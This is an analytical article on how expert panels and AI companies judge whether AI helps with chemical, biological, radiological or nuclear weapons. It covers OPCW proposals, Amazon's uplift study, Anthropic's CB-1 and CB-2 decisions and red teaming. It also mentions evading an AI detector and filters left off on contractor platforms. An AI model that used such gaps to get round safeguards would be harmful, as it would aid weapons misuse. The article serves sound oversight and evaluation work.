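The OPCW's mandate largely explains this. The treaty binds states, so the OPCW can process their declarations, inspect sites and help governments meet their obligations, but it can't order a software company to check its customers. The Director-General had also asked the group which AI applications were mature enough for the organisation to use. Much of the advice is therefore about what the OPCW can do itself, and the even split is a poor guide to how serious the group thinks misuse is.

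The practical exercises are probably the most useful part of the monitoring proposals, because staff will understand a remote laboratory's controls much better after trying to use it than after only reading about it. The OPCW would need enough people with the right skills, which is one reason the group also wants it to hire data scientists and software engineers.

The OPCW would keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. Staff would contact the vendors, tell them about the treaty and encourage safeguards. The group discusses three safeguards: checking who users are and why they want access, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

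This is cheap and sensible, since a small software company may never have thought about chemical weapons. But it relies on goodwill, because vendors can ignore the OPCW. Nobody can add an identity check to copies of an open-source tool that people have already downloaded. A published list of tools without checks would also help people who want to misuse them, so the OPCW may have to keep part of it private.

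**Indicators of misuse.** The group suggests four possible warning signs:

- acquiring or making toxic or controlled chemicals without a legitimate reason
- unusual patterns of questions on a planning platform
- sensitive questions sent through anonymous connections
- rapid development of new ingredients

It proposes workshops with experts from member states to turn these into a proper list. Hotchkiss and Mousannif call them early-warning indicators.

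Most of these signs also describe ordinary research. A company that develops medicines or pesticides makes new ingredients quickly and asks about toxicity all the time. Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, five of whom intend harm, and an indicator flags four of those five but also 1% of everyone else. It produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 250 is correct. These numbers are invented, but any indicator of very rare behaviour has this problem. The list would be most useful for deciding which cases deserve a second look, especially when several signs appear together.

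**Declarations.** Member states regularly tell the OPCW about their chemical facilities and their trade in chemicals on the treaty's lists. Roughly 90 states submit these declarations, in six official languages. Almost a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and the documents run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type the information from these non-standard documents into the OPCW's systems.

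The OPCW group wants an AI system to convert the documents into text, translate them, extract the data and store it in a searchable form, with people checking the results. This could help staff find trade figures that don't match. For example, one state might declare that it exported 10 tonnes of a listed chemical to another, which declares that it imported only 6. Staff should ask about the difference, though the cause may be a clerical error.

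Much of the design comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors face similar paperwork. The agency keeps its system disconnected from outside networks. It also doesn't allow the AI to correct a state's mistakes, because an apparent typing error could be evidence. The group recommends starting with a small pilot.

This is probably the most valuable of the recommendations about the OPCW's own work, because it uses existing technology to address a known problem. However, it won't reveal much about the misuse of AI, because terrorists don't file declarations and a government with a secret programme leaves it out of its declaration.

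### Searching for poisons before an attacker does

In Recommendation 14, the most delicate, the OPCW group suggests using AI to explore chemicals related to known agents and look for ways to make such agents from ingredients that the treaty doesn't list. If the OPCW found such a gap, member states could consider changing the lists, and inspectors could prepare.

Inspectors have to know a chemical's properties to choose the right detectors and protective equipment, but little public information exists about the substances in the four entries that states added to the most tightly controlled list in 2020. AI predictions could give inspectors a first estimate of those properties. Many detectors work by comparing a signal with a library of known chemicals, and AI could also help to identify substances that no library contains.

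The results would be a serious information hazard, because a list of gaps in the controls is also a guide to avoiding them. The OPCW would have to protect the results at least as carefully as states' confidential declarations. The group warns that someone who understands how an AI detector's model works might be able to design a dangerous substance that it classifies as harmless. That is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensor, as the group advises, rather than rely on one model.

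### Why so little is public about radiological and nuclear weapons

None of the three panels discussed earlier had a mandate to assess radiological or nuclear weapons. Other public research on these weapons and AI is scarce, partly because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material, which AI can't supply.

Secrecy also hampers research on nuclear weapons more than on biological ones, because states classify the details of weapon design. If a company asks its model a design question, its staff usually can't tell whether the answer is right. A government weapons scientist could tell them, but confirming a correct answer might reveal a secret. Proper tests therefore need people with security clearance, and the results tend to stay classified.

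In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies may be the first to notice a model's new ability but need weapons experts to judge whether it creates a real danger. They propose a standing forum in which companies and experts would decide together which abilities need closer study or limits.

Researchers could study misuse more easily for radiological weapons than for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant science is public. Few have done so, perhaps because they expect a radiological attack to kill far fewer people than an epidemic would.

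### More than 100 experts at Asilomar

On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute, brought together more than 100 experts to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. They met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California, where scientists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The guests came from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities, according to the institute's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026).

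In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe the conclusions they drew as organisers. They think the public debate concentrates too much on the "bomb in a cave", the fear that terrorists or a technically weak state could use AI to get past the barriers to a weapon. They call the fear legitimate, especially for biology, but point out that a nuclear weapon requires precision manufacturing, testing and a means of delivery as well as the material.

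Shaw and colleagues are more concerned about technically advanced countries. A government that already has laboratories, engineers and perhaps some nuclear material could use AI to solve a particular problem that was holding it up. A country with nuclear weapons might use specialised AI to design more sophisticated ones. They also warn that people outside government could use AI to find weaknesses in civilian nuclear plants.

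The argument about advanced countries is plausible, because advice is most useful to someone who already has everything else they need, but it is still only an argument. To support the claim that AI could help such countries past bottlenecks, Shaw and colleagues cite a 2025 article that Herzog co-wrote, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. If Shaw and colleagues are right, filters on public chatbots won't help much, since a government can train its own model or adapt a downloaded one.

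In June 2026 the organisers published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under these principles, developers should assess new abilities before releasing a model, and consider whether it makes weapons easier to obtain or changes anyone's reasons for wanting them. Oversight should also become stronger as risks increase. The principles contain no test or threshold that a company could apply.

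The conference's five-member secretariat adopted the seven principles after the discussions, without a vote by the participants. Outsiders cannot tell how many participants share the secretariat's views, so the principles cannot be described as an agreement among 100 experts. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027.

### AI in nuclear command is a different question

Much of the public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons is about whether AI should help to detect an attack, advise leaders or launch weapons. This has very little to do with whether a chatbot helps someone build a bomb, because the countries concerned already have nuclear weapons. The danger is that they use them by mistake or in haste, for example because a warning system is wrong or a leader trusts a computer's advice too readily. Unlike chatbot filters, military rules and agreements between governments can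 reduce that danger.

The Asilomar conference covered both subjects. On nuclear command, Berke and colleagues say that AI must never start or authorise a nuclear attack, that people must be able to override it even under severe time pressure, and that states should introduce new command systems only if those systems reduce the risk of nuclear use.

Other expert groups have worked mainly on nuclear command or on preventing nuclear war in general. From January 2022 to December 2024, experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States held a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) supported the dialogue and published a briefing on AI in the nuclear domain. In July 2026, an assembly that included Nobel laureates issued the Rome Declaration. It built on a 2025 declaration in Chicago that proposed ways to keep people in control and preserve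 time for decisions in a nuclear crisis, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*.

These efforts may well matter more for preventing nuclear war than any test of a chatbot, but they don't show policymakers whether AI helps new states or groups acquire nuclear weapons.

### Amazon's test of all four kinds of weapon

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest uplift studies so far, and one of the few to test each kind of weapon separately. Amazon ran the study with the firm Nemesys Insights on a model that had not yet been released.

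The 527 participants were not experts. For the chemical, biological and radiological tests, they had to have taken at least one relevant college-level course but not finished a relevant degree. They wrote attack plans for an invented attacker with a fixed budget. Some could use only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Then 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

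Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological test. They counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants planned | Attack | Attack | Attack | Smuggling of material |
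| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Experts' estimated chance of successful delivery, with AI | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Benchmark from past cases | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |

For chemical weapons, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases, but people who used the model did not write technically better plans than people with a search engine. Good explanations are apparently not hard to find online. The model did help people improve the non-scientific parts of plans they had already written, but not by enough to meet the threshold for "material uplift".

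The radiological finding deserves attention, but it is weaker than a "yes" suggests. Gupta and colleagues describe the technical improvement only for plans written from scratch, although their rule also required it in revised plans. In a comparison with other studies, they call the radiological result "slightly above" the threshold. They don't know why the model helped more with radiological plans and recommend investigating.

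The plan also had to seem likely enough to work, judged against a benchmark drawn from past attempts. Of 42 known radiological plots, three led to the use of a weapon, so the benchmark was 7%. For chemical plots, it was 55% (214 of 387). This difference makes the results hard to compare, because a plan with an estimated 23% chance of delivery passes easily if it is radiological and fails badly if it is chemical. The radiological benchmark also rests on only three cases of weapon use.

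The experts' absolute estimates may also be too high, since a tidy plan can look more feasible than it is. They gave the AI-assisted radiological plans a 21% chance of causing mass casualties, but none of the 42 known plots injured or killed as many as 100 people. The comparison between people with and without AI is more reliable, because any overestimate should affect both groups.

The study measures only planning, because nobody carried out a plan. It also comes from Amazon, which makes the model, though Amazon did publish an unwelcome result. Amazon then added training against the radiological misuse and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no scores for the second test.

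### What a single CBRN score can hide

Companies and governments often treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one category. According to Gupta and colleagues, the safety frameworks of Amazon and Google DeepMind cover all four, as does draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST. However, NIST's detailed appendix on these weapons covers only chemical and biological ones.

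Averages can also hide differences between the four kinds of weapon. If Amazon had pooled its results, it would have found that the model's instruction was expert-level in about 44% of cases, even though the separate results were all either below 30% or above 65%. A pooled uplift score could likewise have hidden how the radiological result differed from the other three.

The four scores may not measure the same thing. In Amazon's nuclear test, participants planned how to obtain material and smuggle it across a border, but not how to build a weapon. They were allowed a budget of $75,000, compared with $7,500 for the other attacks. The study's negative nuclear result is therefore about smuggling by untrained people, and it isn't evidence about Shaw and colleagues' main concern, that AI might help an advanced country design weapons.

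Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping CBRN risks in one category. The same team can run the tests, the same filters can cover several kinds of weapon, and a single rule is easier for executives to follow. One category does little harm if each kind of weapon has its own test and a bad result on any of them triggers safeguards, as happened at Amazon. It does much more harm if a company tests mainly for biological risks and then announces that its model is safe for all CBRN risks.

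## How do AI companies use experts to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold?

Large AI developers write down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, then test new models for them. Experts write many of the tests and try to get dangerous help from the model, but company executives decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic publishes enough for outsiders to follow most of how it decides, mainly in its system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards released with its models.

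### From a written threshold to a decision

The process starts with a capability threshold, which the company writes itself. Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. By May 2026 the policy had reached its eighth version, according to Anthropic's (2026) revision history.

For the automated tests that come next, experts write the questions and often take the tests themselves to provide a human score for comparison. Software can then mark each new model's answers without them. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, such question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

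Specialists then probe the model directly, which companies call red teaming. They usually work with a version without its safeguards, and try to develop a catastrophic scenario with its help. Anthropic asks them to rate how much the model helped, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the resulting plan is, from 0 to 3. A 2 for help means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

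Some companies also run trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic has since run more trials. In one, people who used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, averaged 4.3 critical errors in virology protocols, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's results. These trials test what people can write down, whereas the independent trial with 153 novices tested what people can do in a laboratory.

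According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams inside the company wrote up the results, and a separate internal team criticised their report. Outside experts supplied evidence and advised on the final results, but the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safeguards the model needed.

Critics have long objected to the chief executive's role. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the 2024 version, one participant pointed out that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models, because holding one back might endanger the company. Another replied that the executives only approve or reject a report, which must argue that the model is below the threshold. This helps a little, because someone has to write the argument down and colleagues can criticize it, but the person with the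 incentive still decides whether it is good enough.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches **CB-1** if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

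A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do everything from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 and judges that it has not reached CB-2.

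Anthropic handles doubt differently for the two thresholds. It says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model crosses CB-1, so it assumes the model does. It is also somewhat uncertain about CB-2, but concludes that the model falls short. The cautious rule for CB-1 and the best guess for CB-2 may both be reasonable, but people who see the results side by side could easily think Anthropic applied the same standard of proof to both.

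The safeguards for CB-1 include filters that check conversations as they happen, payments to people who report ways to bypass them, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic calls the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

That rating depends on the safeguards being switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The lapse probably caused no harm, but Anthropic's February 2026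 risk report had not considered these platforms. Even a perfect rating of the model by an expert panel would not have helped with this problem.

### What experts found in Claude Mythos 5.1

The model did very well on most of the automated tests related to CB-1. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse on a test of whether it could get dangerous designs past synthesis screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

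One test for CB-2 gave Mythos 5.1 RNA sequences without telling it their function. The model had to predict how they would score in an experiment and then design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the test, had given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction and the 75th-percentile score on design. In one of its eight attempts, it also beat the best human score on prediction.

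Nothing in these scores would reassure anyone. The case against CB-2 comes from people who worked with the model.

Three chemistry experts rated its help. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0, the score for a model no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. The biology experts' median score was 2, and no expert gave the model a 4. But the experts mostly judged the scenarios they developed with it to be feasible, and thought it very strong on high-level planning and logistics.

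Anthropic also ran an exercise on defence, in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

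Of the exercises in the system card, this one seems to me to come closest to testing CB-2 directly, because it tests whether a model can stand in for a specialist. The results suggest that it nearly can. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, though specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. The graders couldn't tell the teams apart, but with only five teams, that isn't strong evidence. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how well the generalists would have done without it, although seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible.

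Anthropic gives four reasons for its conclusion. The model rarely produced ideas that the reviewers considered new. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it and offered optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It sometimes misreported what published research had found. Its laboratory plans contained figures that turned out to be guesses, or ignored limits on space and staff. Users who knew the field caught these mistakes, but other users carried them forward, which is a good reason to doubt that the model can replace an expert.

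Anthropic discloses that the experts generally used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. It suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the released one, so the experts may have tested a model that was somewhat worse at science. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

Later decisions rely on the same kind of evidence. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises its decisions on three newer models, all of which it treats as having reached CB-1.

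| Model | Main reasons for "not CB-2" | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Experts found weak ideas, judgement and calibration | Expanded |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Experts found no improvement on those weaknesses | Expanded |
| Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests | Same as for Opus 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Less capable than models that fall short of CB-2 | Same as for Opus 5 |

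Haiku 5.5 had only automated tests. It makes sense not to spend experts' time on a small model, but it means that if the experts were wrong about Opus 5.5, the decisions on Sonnet and Haiku also lose much of their support. Rankings can also fail on particular skills. Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 on part of the RNA test.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Before May 2026, the CB-2 threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. It now covers one that can functionally substitute for scarce expertise. The older wording concerned moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas.

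Anthropic presents the change as a clarification, writing in its policy history that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The company has a point, because "significantly help" is vague. A good statistics package significantly helps a team of biologists but shouldn't trigger emergency safeguards. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold when it removes a particular obstacle, the shortage of people who can do this work.

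Critics think that Anthropic has made its threshold harder to reach, and the timing supports them. In *Claude Fable 5*, its system card from the month after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the wording of the old threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic again accepted that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but said they did not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reports.

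I think the critics are right about the effect, whatever the company intended. Suppose a team already has a world-leading specialist, and a model lets her finish in one year instead of three. The model helped her significantly but didn't replace her, so the old wording would probably cover the case and the new wording probably would not. This gap matters because a state programme or a well-funded group may well have such a specialist.

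The change has had less practical effect than it might seem, because Anthropic still expanded its biology safeguards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, restricting access to some research abilities that could be used for good or harm. But Anthropic did this at its own discretion, whereas if the models had reached the threshold, its policy would have required it to justify doing any less.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains more broadly that Anthropic more or less concedes his objections at several points in the August document but does not change its conclusions.

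### A decision that rests on a few people

Automated tests are becoming less useful, because a pass mark that nearly every new model beats can't show whether the latest one is more dangerous than the last. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because models were approaching or passing the scores it had used to rule them out. The same month, thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with that model's release but thought the decision process was breaking down.

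As the tests become less useful, companies rely more on expert opinion. Independent researchers who reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably hasn't reached CB-2, but they objected that the decision depended far too much on subjective ratings from a few people, perhaps fewer than ten.

A small panel can easily miss an opinion that many experts hold. If a quarter of all qualified chemists would give a model the top score, there is a 42% chance that none of three chemists would do so, and a less than 6% chance with ten. No chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a 4, but this is very weak evidence of what chemists in general would think, and the split between two high scores and a zero suggests that opinions vary a lot. The biology ratings are more consistent. The written criticisms are more useful than the scores because several groups independently described the same faults.

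The reviewers also worried that Anthropic had not drawn out its model's best performance. In the RNA test, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems if they can work for longer. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours and two million tokens, but Anthropic also gave it eight earlier attempts to learn from, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

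Anthropic chose the experts and presumably paid them. The panel doesn't appear to have been told what to say, given the published zero and the unflattering remarks about the model. But a low opinion of the model is also what allows its release. For most products, a company wants its testers to be impressed, but here it benefits if they find the model disappointing. A company could influence the result without pressuring anyone, by choosing experts who are bad at using chatbots or by giving them too little time.

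Companies can point out in their defence that few people are qualified to do this work and that it is slow. Anthropic wrote in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that such testing "requires intensive investments of time and subject matter expertise". A panel of 50 virologists for every release is unrealistic, but a panel of 20 for the few models at the frontier may be realistic, given what these companies spend on training them.

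### What outside reviewers are allowed to see

A company can hire outside experts without letting outsiders check its conclusion. Several organisations, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Dyno Therapeutics, helped to build or grade the tests for Mythos 5.1, but each saw only its own part. The independent reviewers found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had assessed the decision on chemical and biological risks as a whole before release, and considered this highly concerning.

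Anthropic already allows such checks on other risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research. Earlier in the year, it used confidential company material to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which took account of changes that it expected Anthropic to make, apparently in response to the review.

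Checking the experts' ratings is harder for weapons, because the transcripts a reviewer would need contain dangerous information. But the companies already let hired experts see the same material. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggested a modest form of outside review, in which an assessor sees all the unpublished data behind the decision, asks follow-up questions and publishes only its conclusions. SecureBio has described a similar arrangement in connection with one of Anthropic's risk reports.

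Governments can also take part. The system card for Opus 4.6 lists biological red teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Anthropic also engages outside evaluators under its compliance framework for legal duties in California and the European Union, and uses their findings in its decisions.

Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps appoint Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewer. According to The Next Web, it had not requested one by the time of the August report. Requesting a review of the CB-2 decision would be the simplest available improvement, since it needs no new law or institution.

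### Would earlier warning levels help?

One proposal is to add warning levels below the existing thresholds, because even an honest company will tend to conclude "not crossed" until the danger is obvious. Showing that a model has reached CB-2 would require evidence about the whole path from design to deployment, which would be unethical to test, whereas a company can show that the model hasn't reached it by pointing to one missing step.

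A company would tie warning levels to things it can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often a human has to correct the model, and would commit in advance to a response at each level. In its crop exercise, for example, Anthropic might have announced beforehand that it would restrict certain research abilities if graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists. It imposed such restrictions anyway, but with an announcement, outsiders would have known what caused them and could have complained if the company hadn't imposed them.

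Google DeepMind's safety framework sets alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached one of these alert thresholds for CBRN.

The main argument against warning levels is that they would have the same weaknesses as the automated tests. Models have passed one supposedly difficult mark after another, and if every model reaches the warning level, people will stop paying attention to it. Companies can also rewrite warning levels as easily as they rewrite thresholds. The proposal leaves open the hard part, which is choosing the measurements. Still, I think the idea is good, mainly because a company that changes a published warning level after seeing a result has to do it in public.

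### Are the thresholds comparable between companies?

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is a "High" rating in biology and chemistry. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model receives this rating if it meaningfully helps novices with a basic relevant background create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied the rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, as Anthropic did when it decided to treat its models as having reached CB-1.

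The definitions look alike but use different baselines. OpenAI's framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, while Anthropic's definition of CB-1 mentions no date. A fixed date keeps later chatbots out of the baseline. If a company instead compares a new model with what people can do today, including with other chatbots, the extra help may look small even when AI as a whole has helped a great deal.

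The higher levels differ more. OpenAI's "Critical" rating covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 now requires a model that can replace the expert. A model that helps the specialist finish her work in one year instead of three might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

Amazon's fixed conditions for "material" uplift leave less room for judgement. Outsiders can check whether Amazon followed them, which is hard to do with a judgement that a model lacks strategic sense. Fixed conditions can still be badly chosen, as Amazon's thinly supported radiological benchmark shows.

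When two companies say their models are below the danger threshold, they may have assumed different attackers and used different baselines and standards of proof. A politician therefore can't tell which company is more cautious by comparing their announcements.

To harmonise thresholds, Anterola and colleagues propose that companies express risk in the common terms of attempts, success and harm. Each company could keep its own tests, as long as it explained how the results affected those three quantities. Until the biological evidence is good enough to put numbers on them, companies could at least agree on wording, such as the same baseline year and description of a novice. This wouldn't require any of them to reveal a dangerous result.

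## How does a finding about risk become a recommendation?

A finding describes what is true or likely, for example that an AI tool makes it easier to redesign a toxin, while a recommendation is a proposal for what somebody should do about it. To make one, a panel has to judge what drawbacks each possible response would have, how much good it would do, whether something else would work as well, and who has the power to act, and biologists can't settle most of these questions in a laboratory.

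Suppose every expert agrees that an AI tool adds a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an epidemic that would kill a million people, which is 500 expected deaths a year. Restricting access to the tool would halve that, saving 250 lives a year. But vaccine researchers use the tool too, so the restriction saves lives overall only if slowing their work causes fewer than 250 deaths a year. Two panels could accept the same estimate of the epidemic risk and give opposite advice because one expects 50 deaths from slower vaccine research and the other expects 1,000. A third panel might leave the tool alone and recommend stricter checks on DNA orders. Recommendations also depend on what their recipient can do, which is why so many of the OPCW working group's recommendations were about the OPCW's own work.

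### The same finding, different advice

The Academies committee found in 2025 that no available AI tool could design a new virus, and advised the US government to watch for that ability without restricting research early. In August 2026 RAND published a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, similarly told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026), but her team wants governments and companies to start building nine kinds of safeguard now. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, also says that designing novel organisms is considerably beyond today's AI, and recommends strengthening safeguards immediately.

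The two reports disagree mainly about when governments should act. According to RAND (2026), some safeguards will take years to build and test, so a government that waits until the danger is undeniable will be unprotected in the meantime. The committee worried more about how restrictions would affect vaccine research. The evidence had also changed a little in the 17 months between the reports, and RAND considered chatbots and AI agents, which the committee mostly left out.

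Synthesis screening is another example. The committee, RAND and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense all accept that screening has gaps. The committee concluded that screening needs more research before it can be an efficient control. RAND wants suppliers to screen more products and customers. The commission wants the government to invest in screening that adapts to AI-designed sequences.

Experts can also agree on what to do while being very unsure of the risk. Participants at a roundtable reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that poor data and the role of tacit knowledge made it hard to set credible baselines for measuring uplift. Many were still confident that governments could reduce the risk now, and they converged on layered defences. A measure can be sensible even when the risk is uncertain if it is cheap, like a household smoke alarm, or has other benefits.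 Disease surveillance, for example, also helps against natural outbreaks. An expensive measure that is useful only against AI-enabled attacks needs much better evidence.

### Leaving the decision to governments

The *International AI Safety Report* sets out what is known but recommends no policy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They leave each government to decide which risk to take.

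There is a good case for panels describing risks without recommending policies. A virologist has no special authority on how many weeks of vaccine delay are worth accepting to make an attack less likely. Countries with very different laws can also use the same report, which would be much harder if it recommended that they all license AI developers.

The drawback is that ministers and their officials, who usually know less about the technology, then have to work out which responses are practical. They may also take different things from the same text. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw picked out model testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, and called for fair access to computing power and data. The British minister Kanishka Narayan also wrote a foreword, mostly about trust, adoption and prosperity.

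Making no recommendations doesn't make the report neutral, because its writers still chose what to cover. They focused on risks at the frontier of AI and included a long chapter on managing them, with sections on technical safeguards, downloadable models and society's resilience. A minister who looks there for options will mostly find the ones the writers thought worth describing.

### If this dataset appears, then run that test

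The Academies committee did make recommendations, but its main advice on misuse is conditional. It asked the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to develop an "if-then" strategy, in which the government watches for particular datasets and AI abilities and responds when one appears. The National Academies report gives four examples:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Researchers find clear links between viral sequences and virulence | Test whether AI models can predict or design virulence |
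| Good datasets link the family trees of viruses to records of how they spread | Check for new AI models of transmissibility that could help design threats |
| AI models can infer from sequences how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more dangerous |
| AI models can predictably generate a new virus that replicates | Assess the risk of weapons development |

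The first two triggers concern data because a developer needs a large, good dataset before training a capable biological model. New data can therefore give early warning of a new ability. The committee also wanted evaluators to consider how easy the technology is to use, how well it would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and what could limit the damage.

All four responses in the table are further investigations. The committee writes that crossing a threshold should activate "risk assessment and mitigation", but it does not specify the mitigation in any of its examples. This makes the approach easy to accept, since nobody loses access to anything when a threshold is crossed, but weaker than an AI company's capability threshold, which is supposed to trigger stated safeguards. Somebody still has to decide what to do if the assessment finds a serious risk,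 and that decision will reopen the arguments about cost that the committee postponed.

The committee had an example of a restriction delaying vaccine research. AlphaFold 3's online service blocked researchers who wanted to use it to develop a vaccine against mpox, because the developers had planned to prevent people from designing certain viral sequences. The researchers got access after several weeks. Developers can also leave data on dangerous agents out of a model's training, but this may make the model worse at designing vaccines.

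*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia commentary, defends the committee on these grounds, arguing that observable indicators are a better basis for policy than speculation about what AI might do, and that blanket restrictions would hold back medicine. That is a convincing argument against blanket restrictions, but few of the bodies that want safeguards now are asking for such restrictions. Guerra, for example, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the goal is "managed access and not blanket prohibitions".

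### Better data for vaccines, and for viruses

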